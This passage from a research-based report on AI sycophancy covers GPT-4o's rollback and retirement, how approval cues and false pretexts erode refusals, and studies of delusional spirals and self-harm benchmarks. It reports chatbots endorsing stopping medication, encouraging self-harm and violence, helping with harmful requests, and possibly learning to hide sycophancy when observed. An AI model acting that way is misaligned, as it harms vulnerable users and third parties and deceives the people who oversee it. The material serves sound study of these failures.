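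These examples cannot show how often each kind of reply occurred, because people share replies that are funny or alarming, and a man who got help harassing his former partner would have no reason to post the conversation. But OpenAI could see far more than these examples, and it similarly said that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". All of these can harm a user who has no bad intentions, and the blocking evaluations mostly tested for users who do have them.

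*OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Adler, who called it concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He is describing misalignment, and the written rule against sycophancy supports his description. The company's intent is a little less clear, though, because managers released the model after testers had raised doubts about its behaviour. They did not intend it to praise people for stopping their medication, but they chose it partly because users enjoyed talking to it.

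### What OpenAI promised

In its first account, OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also planned to let more users test models before release, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.

The second account concentrated on the release process. OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as reasons to block a launch when indirect measurements or testers' judgement pointed to them, even if the A/B tests looked good. Under this rule, the spot checks could have stopped the April update. The company was also adding sycophancy evaluations to the process. It said it would give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

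OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using ratings from users as a reward. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should reduce flattery that people tire of, but not flattery they keep enjoying. OpenAI also promised a choice of default personalities, which respects users' preferences but lets those who want constant approval choose the most agreeable one.

In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. Adler worried that training a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Such a model would produce fewer embarrassing screenshots, but users would find its sycophancy harder to notice.

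### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o remained the default model until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT the same day. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Users complained to Altman in a Reddit Q&A that the new model was worse and asked him to bring the old one back. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some of them had become attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

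In late September, users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages to GPT-4o when the conversation turned emotional or sensitive. They started a petition against the substitution, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained publicly that the substitution was a safety measure, and OpenAI kept it.

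Turley, however, was worried that the safer model was not connecting with users. In October he declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. The pressure to make a chatbot that people would return to had helped HH win in April, and the company still faced it.

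By then families had begun suing OpenAI over GPT-4o's part in their relatives' deaths and breakdowns. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. It acknowledged that some people preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and said their feedback had shaped its newer models, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

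Opponents replied that the 0.1 per cent figure was misleading because free users could not select GPT-4o, and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even 0.1 per cent of its daily users was probably several hundred thousand people.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Two weeks later, more than thirty people held a vigil outside its headquarters in San Francisco, bringing hundreds of paper cranes and messages about how the model had helped them. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed the largest petition to keep it. A study of nearly 1,500 posts found that some people relied on GPT-4o for work and others valued it as a companion. People can miss its warmth without wanting to be flattered, but the two are hard to separate in practice because training other models to be warmer has made them more likely to accept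 users' false beliefs.

In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version, so that anyone could run it. This is apparently GG, the version that OpenAI restored after the rollback and that Altman had included among the sycophantic versions. The coalition argued that this would be safe because OpenAI had rated the model a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings cover dangerous capabilities and don't measure how readily GPT-4o agrees with a person who is unwell.

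OpenAI had not responded by October. After the model left ChatGPT, developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. But the company scheduled the original May 2024 version for removal on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will leave the interface on 14 January 2027.

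## How agreeableness becomes help with a harmful request

Most of the alarming replies users shared in April 2025 endorsed something the user already believed or had already done. A request for frightening messages is harder for a model to go along with, because developers train models to refuse such requests. When a model writes the messages anyway, agreeableness is one of several possible explanations, and a tester can only tell which is right by comparing the model's replies under different conditions.

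### How an approval cue tips the balance

A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step the network gives every possible next token a probability. The harasser's message makes two conflicting openings more likely. His stated purpose resembles the examples in refusal training, which raises the probability of an opening such as "I can't help with that". His remark that a good assistant would take his side resembles conversations in which agreeable replies earned high rewards, which raises the probability of an opening such as "Of course". Nothing in the network guarantees that the refusal will be the more likely of the two.

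*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a chat model that answers immediately must decide whether to refuse before it produces its first token, while a reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought first. In the four open models studied, the chain of thought affected the outcome, and a model wavered much less between refusing and complying once a particular chain was fixed. In models that had learned by imitating a larger one, small differences in the chain's opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. The study did not test approval cues, but a chain of thought that begins with how upset a user is would presumably end differently from one that begins with the woman he wants to frighten.

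A simple formula, of the same form as the one that turns raters' choices into scores, shows why a cue can matter greatly for one request and hardly at all for another. If r is the strength of the pull towards refusing and p the strength of the pull towards pleasing the user, then

probability of complying = 1 / (1 + e^(r − p))

When r is 2 units larger than p, the model complies about 12 per cent of the time. A cue that adds 1.6 units to p raises this to 40 per cent. If r were 7 units larger than p, the same cue would raise compliance only from about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. If r and p were equal, it would raise compliance from 50 to 83 per cent. No network stores r and p as two numbers, but the formula fits Yao and colleagues' finding that models give up loosely held answers most easily. Approval cues should therefore increase compliance most on harmful requests that refusal training covered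 thinly.

A model can also recognise harm without refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that harmful and harmless requests produce different patterns of activity inside OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, with averages about five standard deviations apart. The pattern linked to refusal is nearly unrelated to the one linked to harm, with a similarity of 0.16 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical. The harm pattern does influence behaviour, since artificially adding it to two other models flipped 33 per cent of one model's judgements and 23 per cent of the other's. Because recognising harm and refusing are separate processes, an approval cue could weaken refusal while leaving recognition intact, though the paper did not test this.

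### Other causes of harmful compliance

A reply that helps the harasser could have any of these causes, and several can operate together.

| Cause | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-seeking | The model would usually decline, but a cue showing what the user hopes for outweighs its refusal training | Adding the cue raises compliance |
| Unrecognised harm | The model does not identify the request as harmful | Asked separately, the model calls the request harmless |
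| Deception | The user hides the purpose behind a false one | The model declines once it has the real purpose |
| Weak refusal training | The model identifies the harm but has no dependable habit of declining | The model often complies with neutral wording too |
| Permissive rules | The developer decided that the model may answer | The published rules allow the reply |
| Obedience | The model follows an order to answer, whatever the user feels about it | A curt order works as well as an emotional appeal |

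Weak training and permissive rules probably account for a good deal of ordinary compliance. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models complied at least partly with 21 per cent of harmful requests, from 8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B to 38 per cent for a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B. They complied with 5 per cent of requests about violent crime but 53 per cent of requests for specialised advice, a category that usually covers medicine, law and finance. A general eagerness to please would not obviously produce such a gap between subjects. More likely, developers gave their models many more examples of refusing to help with violence, and decided to allow quite a lot of medical and legal advice.

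A model that has been deceived into giving harmful help can look as if it is seeking approval. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, mentions reports of models that declined a dangerous question when asked directly but answered when the prompt gave a harmless reason for asking. The paper treats this as sycophancy, or helpfulness taken too far. But a model that believes a false story may be doing what its developer would want if the story were true. Its mistake is about the facts, and a model with no interest in approval could make the same one.

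People who want to get round a model's safeguards can deliberately exploit both weaknesses at once by combining a false reason with flattery or an appeal to loyalty. The man in crisis who begs the chatbot not to let him down isn't trying to manipulate it, but he makes much the same kind of appeal. A model that gives way to such appeals from a manipulator will tend to give way to his too.

### A paired test

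A test like this hypothetical one can separate most of these causes. A tester chooses a harmful request that states the user's purpose and that the developer's rules plainly forbid. She sends it to a model 200 times in neutral wording, and the model complies 24 times (12 per cent). She then sends it another 200 times with only an approval cue added, and the model complies 80 times (40 per cent). Finally, in separate conversations, she asks the model whether the request is harmful, and it answers yes 95 per cent of the time.

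The difference of 28 percentage points is the effect of the cue. With 200 attempts in each condition, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. About 24 of the 80 compliant replies would probably have occurred without the cue, and about 56 depended on it. Any one of the 80 therefore had roughly a 70 per cent chance of depending on the cue, but the tester cannot tell which ones did.

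Even if the model complied every time it failed to see the harm, this would explain only about 5 of the 12 points of compliance under neutral wording. It would not explain the increase, because the request was the same in both conditions. The request states its purpose, so the model was not deceived, and the developer's rules do not allow the reply. Weak refusal training is therefore the likely reason for at least 7 of the 12 points.

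A model that calls a request harmful when asked about it calmly might still fail to treat it as harmful when a distressed user makes it. The tester should therefore also ask whether the request is harmful with the approval cue in place. If the model then said yes only 60 per cent of the time, part of the cue's effect would come from changing the model's assessment of the request, and it would be harder to tell ignorance from approval-seeking.

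The added line must appeal to the model's loyalty without also telling it to answer, or the 28 points will include obedience. The tester can check by adding a curt order with no appeal. If this produced 22 per cent compliance, about 10 of the 28 points could come from the order alone. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, give good reason to expect such an effect. They argue that calling a model sycophantic is always a claim about what it would have said if the user had taken a different view, so they gave six models pairs of prompts that differed only in which answer the user leaned towards. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times as often a model chooses an answer when the user leans towards it as when the user leans away. On moral disputes, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, a ratio of about 3.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, a ratio of about 1.3. Scores rose most consistently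 when users put their view as a command. When Llama 4 Scout had to choose the better of two answers, a hesitant command produced a ratio of about 2 and a confident one about 68, while questions had almost no effect.

Wang and colleagues' experiment on harmful requests is the closest real version of the paired test. Their added lines also told the models to answer, and they didn't separately measure whether the models recognised the harm, so the models may have complied partly because they were told to and partly because they missed the harm. They sent each request only once in each wording, which measures a model across many requests but gives little information about how often any one request succeeds.

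Compliance is sycophantic if a less approval-seeking model would have declined, whereas removing the cue shows only that a reply depended on the cue. Wang and colleagues made a comparison that the invented test lacks, giving the same pressured requests to models before and after training on sycophantic replies. After training, refusal fell by 25 points in the middle-sized model, nearly as much as in the largest. When they limited how much sycophancy the largest model learned, its refusal rate on pressured requests was 26 points higher than the fully sycophantic version's, about five times its gain on plain requests. In the smallest model, however, one version was 43 points less sycophantic but refused 7 points fewer plain requests. Agreeableness therefore seems to explain some compliance under pressure and little of the compliance with plain requests. The researchers picked some of these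 versions after exploratory work, so the exact sizes of the gains are less certain than the direction.

### Writing false medical claims on request

In *When helpfulness backfires* (*npj Digital Medicine*), Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would write something they had the knowledge to recognize as false. They took 50 drugs that have both a generic and a brand name and asked five models for text that treated the two names as different drugs. A patient might make the same mistake by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The group had earlier found that all five models could match such names almost perfectly.

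GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models complied with 47. The larger Llama 3 model did best, but it rejected only 21. When the researchers added to the prompt that the model was allowed to reject the request, GPT-4o rejected 31 and GPT-4 rejected 32, but the Llama models hardly changed. When the prompt also reminded the model to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each rejected 47 and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. The smaller Llama model also began to reject requests, but in 33 of the 50 cases it rejected the request without giving the right reason.

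Chen and colleagues call the original behaviour sycophancy, because the models had the facts and went along with the user's implied belief. The effects of the two hints suggest a mixture of causes. Permission to refuse was enough on its own to take GPT-4o from no rejections to 31, as if it had been treating the request as an order. The reminder about the facts added more rejections, so the model seems to have failed in some cases because it did not use what it had learned. The requests contained no flattery or plea for support, so the study shows that models often carry out a request built on a false premise, but not that they do so to win approval.

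All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are much firmer about medical facts. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models by having a user insist on a wrong answer. On clinical facts with a single correct value, no model adopted the wrong answer in more than 5.8 per cent of conversations. The tasks differ, however, and a model that rejects a false claim about a drug in an argument might still write a leaflet that assumes the claim is true.

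### Endorsing what users do to other people

A user may also seek approval for harming someone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) measured how often eleven models endorsed users' conduct in three datasets. The first had 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong; in every case, the community had decided they were. The third had 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions in 18 categories, including self-harm, deception and harm to relationships.

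On the advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the paper reports that the models' average rate was 47 per cent higher. The models on average said the user was not at fault in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts. They endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions.

The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues selected posts where the community had blamed the user. Any second judge who sometimes disagreed with the forum would score above zero, even one with no interest in pleasing anyone. The harmful actions have no human comparison. Both percentages also count only replies that took an explicit position. A typical model took one on about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful actions, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. That is still more than 600 endorsements from one model, and the researchers found much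 the same pattern when they counted implicit approval as well.

These replies validated users rather than carrying out tasks for them, but two experiments in the same paper found that validation can change what a person intends to do. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute in which most people had judged the narrator to be wrong, then read either a sycophantic or a critical reply from a chatbot. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants who received sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.5 and 0.5 points. The researchers measured these intentions immediately afterwards and did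 not find out what participants went on to do.

The sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or how that person might see it. This may partly explain how taking a user's side can lead to helping him do harm. In the harassment case, the former partner is the reason to refuse, but a reply entirely about the man's feelings leaves her out.

### How far framing moves agreement

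How often a model agrees with a user can depend heavily on the role that the prompt gives it. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, pairs of opposite statements, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". The main prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and share its genuine opinion. On seven topics the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took, agreeing 93 per cent of the time on average. The rate fell to 5 per cent with a neutral prompt and to 2 per cent with one that asked for an expert's honest assessment.

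Testing both a statement and its opposite matters because agreement with one alone can look like sycophancy. The model agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than films, but it disagreed about as often with the opposite statement, so it apparently had a stable preference for books.

The drop from 93 to 5 per cent came on questions like tea versus coffee, where a model has little reason to hold a view. The casual prompt also asked for an opinion instead of a balanced analysis, so tone was not the only difference. Even in the casual conversation, the model agreed with plain falsehoods, such as the Earth being flat, less than 6 per cent of the time. A friendly tone seems to sway a model mainly where its position is weak. Refusal training gives a model a firmer position on most harmful requests, so there is little reason to expect a casual tone to change compliance with them by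 90 points.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested more specific cues. They presented the same situations to nine open models in eight wordings, in which the user was, for example, neutral, confident, upset or seeking reassurance. When the user sought reassurance by asking outright for agreement, agreement with unsupported statements rose by 22 points, and the share of replies that sided with users whom Reddit had blamed rose by 15 points. Two reworded versions of this cue had nearly the same effect. Expressing distress changed the two rates by only −1 and +5 points.

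How readily a model yields depends on how far the new view is from its own and where that view comes from. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave each model an argument for a different position. The models readily moved to positions one or two points away. When the new position was four or more points away, they became less sure of their original answer but almost never adopted the new one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did in 157 attempts. Views that the prompt described as the model's own earlier judgement had more influence than the same views from someone else. The more capable models also resisted a majority of other AI agents but gave way when all of them agreed.

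If the same pattern held for harmful requests, a model would be more likely to agree to something slightly worse than it normally allows than to something far outside its rules. That could matter a great deal in a long conversation, where each request may go only slightly further than the last. But the researchers found the pattern in moral dilemmas and not in factual questions, so it may not extend to harmful requests either.

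### Problems with measuring sycophancy

Critics of this research object that a single sycophancy score predicts little about how a model will behave. Yang and colleagues collected 103,939 replies from eight models, two of which they ran a second time with maximum reasoning. Each conversation began with one of 200 questions, and the user then pushed a particular answer three times. The pushes came in 13 styles, including repetition, bad arguments and emotional appeals. With reasoning off, the share of conversations that ended with the model adopting the user's answer varied widely by type of question.

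| Type of question | Model adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Logic puzzles where many clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The researchers fitted a statistical model to these results and measured how much worse its predictions became when they left out each factor. Leaving out the type of question worsened the predictions about 3.5 times as much as leaving out which AI model was replying, and more than 50 times as much as leaving out the style of pressure. This suggests that an AI model's average score depends largely on which questions the tester chose.

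Their explanation is that a model resists when it can easily check a claim or when its training has given it a rule against agreeing. Neither condition applies to personal choices, where rates ran from 39 per cent for Grok 4.3 to over 99 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. In 53 of the 303 conversations where a model offered details of crisis services, it also endorsed the user's choice. In the delusion case, whether the man should stop taking his medication is partly a medical question and partly a decision about his own life, and a model that treats it as a personal decision will probably agree with him.

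Yang and colleagues also found that the style of pressure hardly mattered. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0 per cent of conversations, bad arguments in 12.9 per cent and emotional appeals in 13.2 per cent. Their experiment made a different comparison from that of Wang and colleagues, who found that added pressure had large effects. All 13 of Yang's styles stated the answer the user wanted, so even plain repetition contained an approval cue. Of the adoptions that lasted to the end of a conversation, 84 per cent began with the first push. The neutral version in a paired test must therefore show no preference at all. A tester who compared a polite request for agreement with a tearful one might find no difference and wrongly conclude that the model was not sycophantic.

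Some apparent sycophancy is really uncertainty. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reserves the term "pure sycophancy" for cases where a model was completely certain of its answer before the user objected, and argues that current tests mix these cases with ones where it was unsure. On the harder puzzles in Yang and colleagues' study, models gave in to the user in 35.5 per cent of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5 per cent when they could. When the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, neither gave in on any reasoning problem. On personal choices, maximum reasoning cut Claude's rate of agreement from 44 to 25 per cent but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90.

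A model may similarly be unsure whether a request is harmful. If it cannot tell whether menacing letters are for a stage play, it has some reason to accept the user's word, and its help would not show that it was seeking approval. The paired test includes a question about harm to detect such doubt.

Human judgement is often missing from these measurements. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* reviewed studies that used five methods, such as giving the user an invented identity or asking "Are you sure?", and found that none of them measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. It recommends a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that only compare outputs. More recent studies have used human judgement, usually to check an AI judge. Huang and colleagues' judge, a version of GPT-4, matched human labels 86 per cent of the time after they excluded unclear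 cases. Most disagreements were over replies that showed empathy without clearly endorsing the user's view, or that partly agreed and then added a qualification. Yang and colleagues used two AI judges, and human annotators confirmed 118 of 120 verdicts on which the judges agreed. Where the judges differed, people sided with each about equally often.

An annotator who reads a transcript and the user who received the reply may disagree about whether it was flattery or support. But users tend to prefer sycophantic replies, as Cheng and colleagues found, so a user's opinion is a poor test of whether a reply was good for him. The harasser, for example, would presumably be pleased with the reply he got. For harmful requests, a more useful human judge would be someone who can say whether the reply would help a person do harm. Wang and colleagues left that decision to an AI judge, which counted any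 usable step towards the harmful goal as compliance, even if the reply also contained a warning.

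## How agreement deepens delusions and suicidal thinking over long conversations

Yang and colleagues tested conversations of only four turns, but some people exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. Over that length, each agreement can make the next one more likely. Researchers call the result a delusional spiral, in which the user's false belief and the chatbot's agreement strengthen each other.

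### How the loop works

The man in the delusion case would probably announce a divine mission only after some conversation. Suppose he first asks for help with poor sleep and mentions that he keeps noticing the same number. The chatbot replies that most people are too distracted to notice such things. A few messages later he wonders whether somebody is sending him the number, and the chatbot calls this a profound question. He grows more certain and says that a higher power has chosen him and that his wife doesn't understand. The chatbot starts to write about "your mission". When he says that his tablets muffle the signal and asks whether to stop taking them, it agrees that he should.

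If he had asked that question in his first message, the chatbot might well have told him to call his doctor. But with each new message, the software sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. By the time the man asks about his tablets, the model is continuing a conversation in which he and the chatbot have treated the mission as real for fifty messages, and the whole transcript acts as an approval cue.

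Starting a new conversation might break the loop, but stored memory can extend it by carrying notes from old chats into new ones. Users sometimes do the same by hand. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another.

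Agreement can deepen suicidal thinking in the same way. A man in crisis might write that nobody would miss him. A chatbot that echoes his despair and never asks whether anyone might miss him does harm even without approving of suicide, because it makes his hopeless view seem more certain.

Sympathy is usually a good response to distress, but it becomes risky when the distress rests on a delusion. If a man is frightened because he thinks his doctors are conspiring against him, comforting him about the conspiracy confirms his belief in it. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), clinical guidance recommends non-collusive empathy instead. Like the Model Spec's rule, this means affirming the patient's feeling but not the belief. It also means steering the patient towards coping, safety and professional help.

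### A model with a perfectly rational user

Even a careful, clear-headed person could fall into such a loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this with a mathematical model whose user reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives. In their example, vaccines are safe, but the user is unsure whether they are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps.

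1. The user states one of the two beliefs. She picks it at random, in proportion to how strongly she holds each.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as two news stories. Each story is alarming with probability 0.6 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.4 if they are safe.
3. The chatbot mentions one story. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would most strengthen the belief the user has just stated, and invents the story if necessary.
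4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the reply was impartial.

Each reply has probability π of being sycophantic. A sycophantic reply backs whatever the user said last, and the chatbot has no aim of persuading her of anything in particular.

An alarming story is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. Each reassuring story divides those odds by 1.5. If she starts from even odds, her confidence in the false belief depends only on how many more alarming stories than reassuring ones she has heard.

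| Alarming stories minus reassuring ones | Odds on the false belief | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reaches 99 per cent confidence in the false belief within 100 rounds, which takes twelve more alarming stories than reassuring ones. With an impartial chatbot this happens less than 1 per cent of the time, because 60 per cent of the stories she hears are reassuring. With an always sycophantic chatbot it happens half the time. After one alarming story she is 60 per cent sure the danger is real, so she says so 60 per cent of the time, and each time the chatbot tells her another alarming story.

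With the same numbers, even modest sycophancy can reinforce a user's false belief. Suppose she is already almost sure that vaccines are dangerous and says so in every round. An impartial chatbot would slowly bring her back towards the truth, but if more than one reply in six is sycophantic, she hears alarming stories more than half the time and drifts further from it. The paper roughly estimates the sycophancy rate (π) of real models at 50 to 70 per cent. In its simulations, with 10,000 conversations at each rate, spirals were already significantly more common at 10 per cent than at zero.

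A chatbot that never makes anything up can still cause spirals by choosing which true stories to tell. The researchers found that a chatbot that invented stories at random, without regard to the user's opinion, caused some spirals, but fewer than one that invented stories to please her. A chatbot that reported only true stories, but chose the ones that suited her, also caused fewer spirals than the one that invented stories to please her, but more than an impartial one. Even though vaccines are safe, a chatbot with two true stories about them to choose from finds at least one alarming story 64 per cent of the time.

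Warning the user also helped, but only partly. The researchers gave her full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and let her estimate π during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 10 and 50 per cent they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. They declined at higher values of π because such constant flattery is easy to detect. With a warned user, the truthful chatbot did more damage than the one that made things up, probably because selective use of true stories is harder to detect.

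The model's user hears only from the chatbot, while a real user may also hear from a doctor or a sister. The model's user also responds to evidence, whereas the standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. The model therefore describes how someone might form a false conviction better than how an ill person holds on to one. It does show that the user's poor reasoning is not enough to explain the false conviction.

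### The same idea tested on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion by treating sycophancy as biased sampling. The user in their model also reasons by Bayes' rule. He states a guess, and the chatbot offers examples. A sycophantic chatbot draws them from the world as it would be if his guess were right, whereas examples drawn from the world as it is would move his beliefs towards the truth. He takes each example as independent confirmation, although the chatbot chose it because of his guess.

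They prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis stays where it started, so the group as a whole learns nothing, even though each user grows more confident in their own guess. This fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that users who began evenly divided were still evenly divided after talking to a fully sycophantic chatbot, with half of them certain of the wrong answer.

Unlike Chandra and colleagues, Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment, with 557 people. They used a classic puzzle in which participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must work out the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence from GPT-5.1. A confirming chatbot would answer "increases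 by 2" with 8, 10, 12, and a disconfirming one with 2, 8, 14, though both sequences obey the true rule.

| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed sequences that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Behaved as GPT-5.1 does by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

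The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one instructed to confirm. People who saw random numbers found the rule five times as often, and most of those in that group who did not find it at least learned that they had not. More participants dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating (16 per cent, against 2 per cent in the confirming group), but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

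A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was instructed to praise their thinking but not told which numbers to show. Participants found the rule 11.8 per cent of the time, so praise did no obvious damage beyond that of the default chatbot. The chatbot's choice of examples held people back. GPT-5.1 may have chosen confirming examples because it took a stated guess as a request to illustrate it, which Batista and Griffiths list as a possible cause alongside training on approval. A number puzzle is also very different from a belief in a divine mission, since nobody's identity depends on the puzzle's answer.

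### What real conversations show

The best real-world evidence comes from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and shared their chat logs with researchers. Moore, Anthis and colleagues used a language model to help sort the 391,562 messages. Its labels agreed with human labels about as well as the human labels agreed with each other. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts a third of the time.

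These figures describe conversations that went badly, so they cannot show how often this happens. They also don't show whether the user or the chatbot was leading the other. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied this second question in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using nearly the same logs. They marked every message that endorsed a delusion and fitted a statistical model in which each such message makes later messages more likely to do the same, with an effect that fades from turn to turn. The model included four effects: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and each one's on their own later messages.

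A version of the statistical model with no path from chatbot to user fitted the logs far worse than the full version. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's own earlier delusional messages had the largest influence on what it said next. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, while each of the other paths raised the odds by 50% or less.

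If a chatbot keeps affirming the mission mainly because it has already done so, sycophancy may explain its first agreement better than its later ones. Training it to flatter less would still prevent some first agreements, but developers would also need to teach it to recover once it has gone wrong. An outside cause, such as a worsening illness that keeps a user on the same subject for weeks, could also produce some of the pattern the study found. An experiment would settle the matter, but running one would be unethical.

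### Tests of delusion and self-harm

Researchers have therefore turned to scripted users. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each, which move from small talk through early delusional ideas and fixed belief to a plan of action. The plans include self-harm, medical neglect, financial ruin and harm to others. The user states the danger openly in eight of the conversations and hides it behind ordinary-sounding requests in the other eight. An AI judge scored eight models on confirming the delusion and on enabling harm, each from 0 to 2, and counted the turns, out of a possible six, in which the model pointed the user towards help.

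| Model | Confirming delusions | Enabling harm | Turns offering help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

In 51 of the 128 runs, the model never suggested that the user seek help. Models that confirmed a delusion also tended to assist with the harmful plan, with a correlation of 0.77. Pooled across the eight models, scores were markedly worse when the user hid the danger. An approval-seeking model has just as much reason to give way to an open request, so this looks more like a failure to recognise harm than an attempt to please. The scripts were fixed in advance, and the user grew more deluded whatever the model replied, so the test measures how models respond to a delusional user but not how their replies affect the user.

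*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. It took 589 excerpts from the harmed users' logs, mostly about 20 messages long, stopped at each user message and had a newer model write the next reply. In the original logs, 86 per cent of the replies at these points showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's belief. The figure was 16 per cent for GPT-5.4, 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70 per cent for one version of Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence 63 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent in the original logs.

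Newer and larger models were not reliably better, and good performance on one kind of behaviour was a poor predictor of performance on another. A small Qwen model was among the least likely to go along with delusions, yet it discouraged harm only 5 per cent of the time. The researchers could read a larger Qwen model's reasoning, in which it often excused its replies as fiction or role-play. This misreading of the situation may or may not be related to pleasing the user.

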